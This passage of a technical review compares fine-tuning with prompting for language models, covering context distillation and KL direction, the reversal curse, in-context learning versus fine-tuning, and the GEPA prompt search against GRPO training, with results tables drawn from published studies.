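
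A hyperparameter sweep also can't supply a missing training signal. If none of a model's attempts earns a reward, a higher learning rate only multiplies a gradient of zero. On the hidden-parity task, a higher learning rate would only amplify noise. In both cases the evaluator needs different training data.

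## Can training copy the effect of a prompt that is already known?

Training can usually copy the effect of instructions or general advice, and the trained model often scores higher than the prompted one. When the prompt is a document full of facts, the best weight changes have generally recovered between half and four-fifths of its benefit. Both results concern known prompts, the case most favorable to the findability claim.

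### One gradient step on the prompt itself

The simplest approach is to train on the prompt's own text. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B on a passage for a single gradient step, then asking a question about the passage without including it in the prompt. The model answered 47.3% of questions correctly on SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, compared with 87.7% when the passage was in the prompt.

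They then searched for starting weights from which one step would do more, a method called meta-training. Let θ′ be the weights after one step from the starting weights θ, taken to lower the loss from predicting a passage's own tokens. For a passage c and a question q, meta-training adjusts θ to minimize, over many passages and questions,

KL(original model given c and q ‖ model θ′ given only q) + λ × general language loss

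It computes the gradient through the single step, so θ changes according to how well the model answers after that step. The second term, weighted by λ, preserves the model's general ability. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the correct answers as targets instead of the prompted model's answers. The results were very similar, and the meta-training scores below come from the version with correct answers. WikiText is a collection of encyclopedia text, and its task was to predict how a passage continues.

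| Dataset | With the passage in the prompt | One ordinary step | One step after meta-training | One step after meta-training, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.7% | 47.3% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| WikiText | 43.0% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 38.3% |

On SQuAD, the LoRA version closed about 61% of the gap between ordinary training and prompting, and the full version closed about 28%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LoRA did better because its restriction limits overfitting when data is scarce. The other two tasks used sentences about invented people. After meta-training, one step was nearly always enough if the question kept the order of the original sentence, but it worked less well if the question reversed the order, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

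The gains depended on training on the right passage, and a step on an irrelevant one lowered accuracy. They also hardly transferred between datasets. A model meta-trained on WikiText and then fine-tuned on SQuAD's format scored 47.8% on SQuAD after one step, against 47.3% with no meta-training. When trained on 16 passages at once, the meta-trained model lost its advantage, scoring 39.6% against the ordinary model's 42.6%. Meta-training specifically for 16 passages raised its score only to 46.6%.

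A one-step experiment can show that good weights lie within a step of some starting point, but a longer run might do better, so 47.3% may not be the most that training on a passage could achieve. The higher scores also come from a different starting model, which took about 82,000 SQuAD examples to prepare, whereas an evaluator has to start from the weights of the model under evaluation.

### Training on the prompted model's answers

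In context distillation, a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the prompt. The student starts from the same weights and doesn't receive it. For a question x and an answer y, training minimizes

loss = Σₜ D(teacher's probabilities given c, x and y up to token t; student's probabilities given x and y up to token t)

where D measures the difference between two distributions. Each token of the answer therefore provides a whole distribution as a target, which is far more informative than a grade for the complete answer.

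The experimenter has to choose whether the teacher or the student generates y. In off-policy distillation the teacher generates it, so the student trains on good answers from the start. But the student trains only on the teacher's text, and when it later makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything in training. In on-policy distillation the student generates y, and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it at each token. The student learns to recover from its own mistakes, but it gets little training on text it never generates.

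The other decision is the direction of the KL divergence. If q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) is the student's, then

forward KL = Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

reverse KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

A perfect match with the teacher minimizes both, but their gradients with respect to the student's logit for a token are very different:

forward: p(a) − q(a)

reverse: p(a) × [log(p(a)/q(a)) − reverse KL]

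*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) points out that the factor p(a) makes the reverse-KL gradient vanish for tokens the student considers unlikely. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.001. The gradient for that token's logit is about −0.99 with forward KL and −0.011 with reverse KL, so a step of plain gradient descent raises the logit about 86 times as far with forward KL. If the student's probability is one in a million, the ratio is about 54,000. Adam's rescaling probably helps only partly, because each weight's gradient combines many tokens and the ones with large gradients dominate.

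Forward KL has a weakness too. It heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to any continuation the teacher might produce, which can spread the student's probability over too many continuations. Reverse KL allows the student to concentrate its probability on a few continuations that are likely under the teacher.

### Instructions and advice

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, distilled two kinds of prompt. The first was instructions that an automatic method had optimized for answering medical questions or for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards. The second was advice the model had written for itself after attempting math problems or two grid games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. In the table, off-policy runs use forward KL and on-policy runs use reverse KL. All scores are percentages, and teacher and student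 are the same size.

| Model and prompt | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
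| Qwen3 8B, math advice | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Frozen Lake advice | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban advice | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The student beat the prompted model in every row after only 50 training steps. Some of the smaller margins may not be real. In the math and game experiments, Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and reported whichever version scored best on the test questions, which favors the student. The games had only 128 test cases, so a score near 50% has a standard error of more than four points.

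A follow-up by much the same team, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by always using the final version of the student and averaging over ten random seeds. On Sokoban, Qwen3 4B scored 7.5% without advice, 18.2% with it and 21.4% after distillation. On Frozen Lake, the corresponding scores for Qwen3 1.7B were 7.3%, 23.8% and 31.1%. So the student can overtake its teacher. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the student's extra practice on many new game positions, with the teacher's probabilities acting as a detailed reward.

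They also found a prompt whose effect distillation did not copy. Raw records of earlier Sokoban games, used in the prompt instead of advice, raised the score from 7.5% to 10.9%, but the distilled student scored only 7.8%.

Results are more mixed for soft prompts. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 400 vectors and distilled them on-policy with reverse KL.

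| Model and task | No prompt | With soft prompt | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, science | 29.3% | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, tool use | 7.2% | 47.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, biology | 32.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, math | 16.4% | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, science | 33.7% | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, tool use | 46.4% | 53.1% | 51.5% |
| Phi-4-mini, biology | 22.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
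| Phi-4-mini, math | 55.2% | 59.2% | 61.4% |

The student fell short in three of the eight cases. The largest shortfall was 11 points in biology, which is five or six answers on a 50-question test.

Ma and colleagues also compared loss functions on Qwen3 1.7B. In math, the student scored 51.0% with reverse KL but 13.0% with forward KL, below the untrained model's score. On the other three tasks, the choice of loss made little difference. Both math runs used the same teacher, questions and starting weights. Suitable weights existed, since training with reverse KL reached them, but an evaluator who had tried only forward KL would have wrongly concluded that training couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect.

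A student can match the score a prompt achieves without having absorbed the prompt. If the student had absorbed it, putting the prompt back should make no difference. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation. In eight of them, the student did well without the prompt, but restoring it lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. In another group of combinations, the prompt still helped, a sign that the student had copied it incompletely.

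To measure copying, an experiment must also use the same model as teacher and student. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, worked on translating English into formal logic. They tested an instruction to use one consistent name per concept. Adding it to Qwen3 1.7B's own prompt lowered the model's average accuracy on one dataset by 2.4 points. When they gave it to a 4-billion-parameter teacher instead, the 1.7B student scored 13 points higher on a strict measure of consistency than it did after distillation without the instruction. The student learned how a larger model uses the instruction, so its score doesn't estimate what prompting could achieve with the small model.

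### Documents full of facts

A document's effect is harder to copy because much of its content is new to the student. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, tested Qwen3 8B on five sets of documents. For each document, another model wrote questions, and Qwen3 answered them with the document in its prompt. Each document had its own student, which was trained to match those answers without the document in its prompt.

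| Documents | Average length in tokens | No document | Document in prompt | LoRA student | Fully fine-tuned student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 11,700 | 37.5 | 87.4 | 75.3 | 69.0 |
| Stories and articles | 5,713 | 43.6 | 82.5 | 73.7 | 72.8 |
| Research papers | 4,751 | 19.2 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 39.8 |
| Earnings reports | 1,026 | 2.9 | 66.8 | 49.0 | 41.6 |
| Technical support notes | 1,509 | 21.1 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
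| Average | | 24.9 | 73.6 | 64.5 | 59.8 |

On average, LoRA recovered 81% of the document's benefit and full fine-tuning 72%. The gap seems to depend less on the document's length than on how many exact details the student has to reproduce that it couldn't have guessed. It is widest for the earnings reports, which are the shortest documents, and it disappears for the support notes. Answering a question about an earnings report requires picking the right figures out of text and tables and putting them into a formula, so one wrong number makes the answer wrong. The math advice that Ye and colleagues distilled could run to 16,000 tokens, and the student still overtook the prompted model.

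Full fine-tuning can make any weight change that LoRA can, so better weights than the ones it found certainly existed. Rakotonirina and colleagues link full fine-tuning's lower scores to forgetting, which damaged the model's general abilities and sometimes the format of its answers. LoRA's shortfall is harder to explain. Making the LoRA additions larger helped only up to a point. Cartridges, a method that trains stored vectors for the model to read in place of the document, averaged 70.6 with the same training data and loss, and scored 62.7 on earnings reports, against LoRA's 49.0. So missing information in the data can't explain the whole gap. Like the prefixes in prefix-tuning, the stored vectors let the model look things up, and ordinary weights may be worse at that.

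A single LoRA student trained on all 380 earnings reports together did much worse, scoring 13.0. Its fixed weights had to hold every document at once, whereas the document in a prompt can change with each question.

Cho and colleagues found wider gaps when they trained a separate student on each of 20 research papers and 20 biomedical articles, using 600 to 1,300 questions per document. For the research papers, they scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.148 without the paper and 0.764 with it. On-policy distillation with reverse KL reached 0.390, off-policy distillation with forward KL reached 0.442, and the best method reached 0.558, or about two-thirds of the paper's benefit. Qwen3 8B scored 0.157 without the paper and 0.701 with it, and the same three results were 0.302, 0.409 and 0.442. On-policy training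 had done better than off-policy training in most of Ye and colleagues' experiments, so which method works better can depend on whether the prompt contains instructions or facts.

This training does not require questions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) splits each document into a beginning and an end. The teacher predicts the end after reading the beginning, and the student learns to make the same predictions without seeing the beginning.

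### Tokens the student would never write

To find out why on-policy distillation struggles with facts, Cho and colleagues built documents that no model could have seen. Each document listed 64 keys with a random code for each, and the student had to learn the codes. They varied the codes' length and the number of possible characters, and ran every combination of author and KL direction for 400 steps.

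The reverse-KL runs learned slowly regardless of where the text came from, as the gradient formula predicts. With short codes made of digits, both forward-KL runs finished learning within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL runs were still improving at step 400. With longer codes and more possible characters, the reverse-KL runs stalled, but the forward-KL runs still matched the teacher.

With forward KL, recall stayed near the maximum at every code length when the student trained on the teacher's text, but collapsed beyond a few dozen tokens when the student trained on its own text (on-policy). Suppose the code is 7K2Q and the student writes 3 first. The teacher's later corrections then apply to text that begins with the wrong character, so they don't teach the student what follows 7, 7K or 7K2. The student has to get each character right before it can practice the next.

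These failures are about findability, because the off-policy runs with forward KL reached weights that stored the codes. The remedy can be surprisingly small. The best method from the document experiments lets the teacher choose some tokens and shifts the loss toward forward KL wherever teacher and student disagree strongly. It sets the teacher's share at each token to

g = 1 − exp(−κ/τ)

where κ is the forward KL at that token and τ sets how large a disagreement has to be before the teacher intervenes. On the biomedical articles, the on-policy student's score, which measures how highly it ranked the right answer, was 0.324. With τ at 10, the teacher supplied only 2–3% of the probability used for choosing tokens, and the score rose to 0.444. With the best setting it was 0.486, still well below the 0.748 that the model reached with the document.

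The same problem appears in reasoning. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, sorted math problems by how often the student solved them in 128 attempts. The teacher received hints the model had drawn from its own attempt and a reference solution. On problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time, on-policy distillation kept much of the hints' benefit and beat off-policy distillation. On problems the student had never solved, off-policy distillation helped substantially but on-policy distillation barely did, although the hints clearly improved the teacher's answers. The result was similar on 100 new problems the student had never solved.

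Hao and colleagues let the student write until it made a mistake, then had the teacher rewrite only the faulty part. With this method, Qwen3 8B's average across eight math benchmarks rose from 31.8% to 48.0%, compared with 41.1% for off-policy distillation and 42.4% for on-policy distillation.

### What a successful copy proves

If a student without the prompt scores as high as the prompted model, its weights are an example of what the existence inequality requires, at least for that prompt and test. This is stronger evidence than the static patches that researchers have computed without training, many of which scored lower than the prompt. A student that scores lower is much weaker evidence that no such weights exist, because attempts with a different loss function or by different researchers have repeatedly succeeded where earlier ones failed.

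The stricter existence claim is that the student behaves as its teacher, the prompted model, did. A matching score is not enough to establish this. An exact copy would score the same as the teacher, so a student that scores higher has learned to behave differently.

None of this carries over to unknown prompts, because there is no prompted teacher to learn from. An unprompted teacher with the same weights as the student assigns the same probabilities, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. Yu, Han and colleagues ran nearly this experiment as a control, except that they also changed the sampling temperature. Qwen3 1.7B's average accuracy went from 53.3% to 53.4% on one logic dataset, from 56.7% to 54.7% on a second, and from 67.0% to 67.2% on a third.

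Rewards provide much less information than a prompted teacher does. In their runs on medical and safety instructions, Ye and colleagues used 6,400 answers of up to 512 tokens each, so the teacher could provide a target distribution at up to 3.3 million positions. Grading the same answers right or wrong would provide at most 6,400 bits, one per answer.

Some of the benefit of distillation may not depend on having the right prompt, though. Hao and colleagues tested a method that gives the teacher shuffled solutions, and it raised Qwen3 8B's math average to 42.3%, almost exactly what ordinary on-policy distillation achieved. Training without the right prompt might therefore produce part of the improvement in math, but it couldn't teach the model random codes or the figures in an unseen earnings report.

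The game experiments show how little we can infer about other prompts from a distilled score. Dong and colleagues deleted the rules of both games from the prompts, so the model had to work them out by playing. The student scored 31.1% on Frozen Lake after learning from one round of its own advice. A second round, in which the improved model played again and wrote new advice, raised the score further. A prompt that restored the rules might do better still, and we could not tell that from the first student's score.

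## Do models learn the same thing from examples in training as from examples in a prompt?

A model can learn different things from the same examples depending on whether it trains on them or reads them in a prompt. Learning from a prompt, called in-context learning, leaves the weights unchanged. It tends to work better when there are few examples, or when the test requires an inference the examples don't state. Further training on the examples, called fine-tuning, tends to work better when there are many examples of the same kind as the test questions. The difference would remain even with perfect optimization, because many weight settings can fit the same examples equally well and still give different answers to other questions.

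### The reversal curse

In the best-known case, *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts, and always after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then asked new questions in both orders. For comparison, they gave the original model the fact in its prompt, along with three worked examples of reversing a fact.

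| Order of the fact | Fine-tuned, same order | Fine-tuned, reverse order | Fact in the prompt, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model had not learned the reverse direction at all. When a question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. When the fact was in the prompt instead, even a version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters could reverse it almost every time.

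Reverse accuracy stayed close to zero when Berglund and colleagues swept learning rates and batch sizes, tried other models, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. It also stayed there when they included other celebrities' facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. They then trained a soft prompt on one of the facts, leaving the weights unchanged, and it failed in the same way. The cause therefore seems to be learning a fact from one order by gradient descent, not storing it in weights. They tentatively suggest that a training step on "A is B" rewards the model only for predicting B after A, not A after B.

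### Why training picks a setting that can't reverse facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked out how this happens in a one-layer transformer that learns facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". To simplify the analysis, they fixed the attention so that the name and the relation count equally. The scores of the possible answers are then

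scores = ½ × (W's column for the name) + ½ × (W's column for the relation)

where W is the product of two matrices that training adjusts. They also gave "wife" the opposite vector to "husband", so its column is the "husband" column with the signs reversed.

The training facts use only the wives' columns and the column for "husband". Bob's column doesn't affect the training loss, so it can contain anything. If it strongly favors Alice, the model fits all the training facts and also answers correctly when asked for Bob's wife. But gradient descent on a product of two matrices tends toward the W that fits the data with the smallest sum of singular values. Ma and colleagues proved that if only one such W exists, it gives every wife the same score when the question is about Bob.

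Adding sentences with no new information can change which W is smallest. If the data also includes "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", the smallest W gives Bob's actual wife the highest score.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 randomly paired couples. When they trained it on only the forward facts, accuracy on the reverse questions stayed around zero. When they added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", reverse accuracy rose to nearly 50%. The training loss fell to zero in both runs, so an evaluator who looked only at the loss would have had no reason to prefer one run to the other.

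The improvement was fragile. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" helped the one-layer model but not Llama. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but 10% when they were three tokens long. With the better sentences and ordinary names, changing only the strength of weight decay moved accuracy between 12% and 55%.

### What has happened to the curse since

Later work mostly confirms that a model learns the reverse direction if the training makes it predict in that direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reverse questions.

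Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary fine-tuning of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 still gave almost no correct reversals. When they preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so the model had to fill in the blanks from what came after them, accuracy on the invented celebrities rose to 45.0%. If they never blanked out the item that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell back to zero. Inside the trained model, a fact and its reverse looked no more related than two unrelated facts, which suggests that the model stored them separately.

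The models may well have learned the relation itself. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. After training on "A is the father of B", a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy under the right training conditions, so it had learned how "father" and "son" are connected. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question named B and asked for A. Training on both orders reduced the problem, and a diffusion model, which doesn't generate text from left to right, did not have it. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) also overcame the curse by changing the model's design.

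*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a reverse question that the original fact answers. For example, "A dog is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a dog.

Large models now have a smaller gap between direct and reverse recall of facts from pretraining. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues collected 1,573 pairs of celebrities and parents by asking GPT-4 for the parents. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity 33% of the time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. The two tests used different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Many facts also appear in both orders in pretraining data, but they may not in an evaluator's fine-tuning data.

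*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also found that reverse questions were no harder when the model only had to judge whether a proposed answer was right, and that reasoning before answering narrowed the gap. So the information was often in the weights, and a prompt that lists candidate answers may recover facts that a direct question misses.

### The same data in training and in the prompt

The reversal curse involves one kind of inference. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds, comparing Gemini 1.5 Flash fine-tuned on a dataset with the same model given that dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with very long prompts and because the documents repeated many facts. They scored answers by which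 of several options the model assigned the highest probability.

The test on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities gave the model a description and four names to choose from. The original model scored near chance (25%). It was nearly always right with the dataset in the prompt, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because, regardless of the description, it chose other celebrities whose names had come last in the training sentences.

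Most of the other tests used made-up words, so that pretraining couldn't help. One set had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. In-context learning again did better, but by a smaller margin. The made-up words may have lowered its score, since it also scored substantially lower when the celebrities' names were replaced with nonsense.

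Another set tested syllogisms. The model learned, for example, that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and then had to pick the right statement about troff and yomp from six options, in this case "All troff are yomp". The model scored above chance after fine-tuning, perhaps because simple word associations give the right answer for some syllogisms, but it scored much higher with in-context learning.

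The gap was smaller on a richer dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, perhaps because the model could infer the answer from other facts in the articles. For instance, the fact that eagles have wings may help the model connect eagles with birds. Both methods did poorly on categories with only one fact in the training data.

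### Adding the model's own inferences to the data

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to fix this. They had a model read the training data and write down what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. In one prompt, they gave the model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and reversals. In another, they gave it the whole dataset and asked for every consequence of one document in light of the rest.

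Fine-tuning on the enlarged data came close to in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and beat it on many of the other tests. Training on each sentence separately also helped. When several versions of a fact are in the same document, the model can predict the later versions from the earlier ones, so it may learn less from them.

The repair is good evidence that better weights existed and that ordinary training could reach them, so the problem was in the original data. But like context distillation, the repair depends on what the model can already do with a prompt, which here means drawing the inferences when it reads the documents. The prompt for single sentences also included an example of a reversal, so its writers already knew which inference was missing. An evaluator who doesn't know which inference is missing can only ask for as many consequences as possible and hope that they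 include the important ones.

### A comparison with formal languages

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons disagree largely because they weren't fair. Some that favored in-context learning fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the data, while others that favored fine-tuning used models of different sizes or different numbers of examples.

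To avoid these problems, they had models learn formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one of them, one symbol turns into either 987 or 87 with equal probability, other symbols turn into sequences of symbols, and the process continues until only digits remain. The strings have no meaning and don't appear in pretraining data. The model needs no instructions, so their wording can't favor one method. A program can check whether any string belongs to the language, and researchers can control how much a new language differs from the original by choosing how many rules to change.

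Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare the losses directly, because the fine-tuned model has different weights and the other model has a different prompt, and either can shift the loss for reasons unrelated to learning the language. Instead, they measured how well the loss separates correct strings from strings that are one edit away from being correct:

AUC = probability that a random correct string has a lower loss than a random incorrect one

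A model that can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

The study covered 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. It compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same strings, using the best number of training passes for the first and the best number of repetitions in the prompt for the second. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better with most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in a few models, such as Mistral-7B. It did worst when the strings used tokens that are rare in pretraining.

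On languages with between one and five changed rules, training on examples and putting examples in the prompt worked about equally well, and both worked well only on the closest language. Similar strings were easy or hard for both methods, but less so as the models learned more, which suggests that the methods reached good scores in different ways.

These results don't contradict those of Lampinen and colleagues, because the tests measure different abilities. A new string from the same grammar resembles the strings the model has already seen, while a reversed fact requires the model to use the data in a way it never did in training. The changed grammars test a third ability, transfer to slightly different rules, and reasoning about the original strings would not reveal which rules had changed.

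### What decides which method does better

The number of examples matters most when the task is to continue a pattern. In one comparison in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while in-context learning got worse, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar on an invented procedure resembling differentiation. In-context learning did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

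Model size also matters, because small models often learn poorly from a prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues switched to a smaller Gemini model, in-context learning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms in the dataset of categories. Ghosh and colleagues found that size only roughly predicted how well models learned from prompts, since some mid-sized models did better than larger ones in the same family.

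In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using models of the same size and the same number of examples. They gave OPT models 16 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on sentences designed to fool models that rely on shared words. At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on these sentences by 11 points when the examples came from one dataset and by 8 when they came from another. At 30 billion, fine-tuning was 2 points behind with the first dataset and level with the second.

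This is evidence that fine-tuning can generalize beyond its training data, even from 16 examples. But the question was the same in training and testing, and only the sentences changed. The results also depended on which version of the model was kept from each run. When that was the version that did best on sentences like those in training, only the largest models did well on the misleading ones. Choosing by performance on the misleading sentences made smaller models look good too, and 50 such sentences were enough for this. A run can therefore pass through weights that generalize well and end with weights that don't, and an evaluator may need some unfamiliar test questions to notice.

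Differences in the type of generalization tested probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. Fine-tuning does well when the test questions are the same kind as those in the training data, but often does poorly when reaching the answer from that data requires a step that isn't in it. All these comparisons use supervised fine-tuning, and reward-based training may fail differently.

Training on examples and including them in the prompt can also work better together than training alone. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a model trained with LoRA to translate English into Efik still improved when its prompt included examples from the same pool it had trained on. So the model had not learned everything useful from its training data.

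But fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using examples in a prompt, as it did in Lee and colleagues' simplified attention model. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to translate English into four languages. When the prompt contained an example closely related to the test sentence, the fine-tuned models did worse than the original ones. Training with randomly chosen examples in the prompt made them do even worse, because they learned to ignore the examples. Mixing random examples with closely related ones preserved the models' ability to use examples, so an evaluator may be able to avoid the damage by choosing the training data carefully.

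### What a low training loss leaves open

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a catalog that gives each program's name followed by its security flaws. The training loss falls almost to zero, and the model can list the flaws of any program in the catalog. But it may still be unable to say which program has a particular flaw, even though the original model could easily do so with the catalog in its prompt.

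In terms of the three brackets, this gap is between the best weights and the favored weights, so better optimization would not close it. The optimizer, weight decay and starting point lead training to one of the weight settings that fit the data, and the size of the gap depends on which one.

A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the model learned from its training examples what it would have learned from the same examples in a prompt. A good score on new questions doesn't show this either if those questions resemble the training data as closely as Berglund and colleagues' same-order questions did.

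Evaluators can check for this failure with little effort by putting as many of the training examples as fit into the original model's prompt and giving it the same test. If the prompted model beats the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned score is not an upper limit on the model's performance. If it doesn't, a different prompt still could, since the evaluator has tried only one.

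## Has a search over prompts beaten a training run on the same task?

In the best-known case, prompts written by a method called GEPA beat a reinforcement learning run on five of six tasks. This result is a counterexample to the findability claim for runs of that size and kind, but it doesn't count against the existence claim. Longer training runs on similar tasks have since beaten GEPA's prompts.

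### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, searched for prompts by having a language model read failed attempts and revise the instructions. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, never changes the weights. It starts from a short prompt and repeats four steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

1. Pick one of the prompts found so far.
2. Run the model with that prompt on three training questions. Record what the model writes, its scores, and any text the grader produces, such as a compiler's error message.
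3. Show a language model the prompt and this record, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
4. Try the new prompt on the three questions. If the score improves, keep the prompt and score it on a separate set of validation questions.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If a system calls the model several times, each time with its own prompt, GEPA revises the prompts in turn.

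One of the systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. Its starting prompt for the second search only named the inputs and asked for a query. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini was a page of advice. For example, it told the model to search for the wider region if the question was about that region and the first search had found the population of a small parish.

A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score can get stuck making small changes to one idea. GEPA therefore keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation question, unless another prompt does at least as well on every question and better on some. It then picks among these in proportion to how many questions each one leads on. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three questions, B solves only the third, and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C, then picks A two-thirds of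 the time and B one-third. It keeps B because B may contain a lesson that A lacks. Across four tasks, this rule improved on the starting prompt by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

### How GRPO uses the same attempts

The training run used GRPO, which gives each attempt in a question's group an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

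If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the failures, with limits on how much the model can change.

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, extended GRPO to systems that call a model several times, and Agrawal and colleagues used their code. Every call in an attempt gets the score of the whole attempt. If the second of four searches went wrong, the score doesn't show which search failed, so training has to average over many attempts to isolate the error.

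### The results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3 8B across six tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and in HoVer the system has to find the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether the system follows precise instructions about the form of an answer. In PUPA, the system has to get help from an untrusted model without leaking the user's personal information. The other two tasks are math.

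| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead over GRPO | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 19.00 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 13.66 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 5.19 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 2.73 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 0.69 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | −6.00 | 1,839 |
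| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 5.94 | 3,936 |

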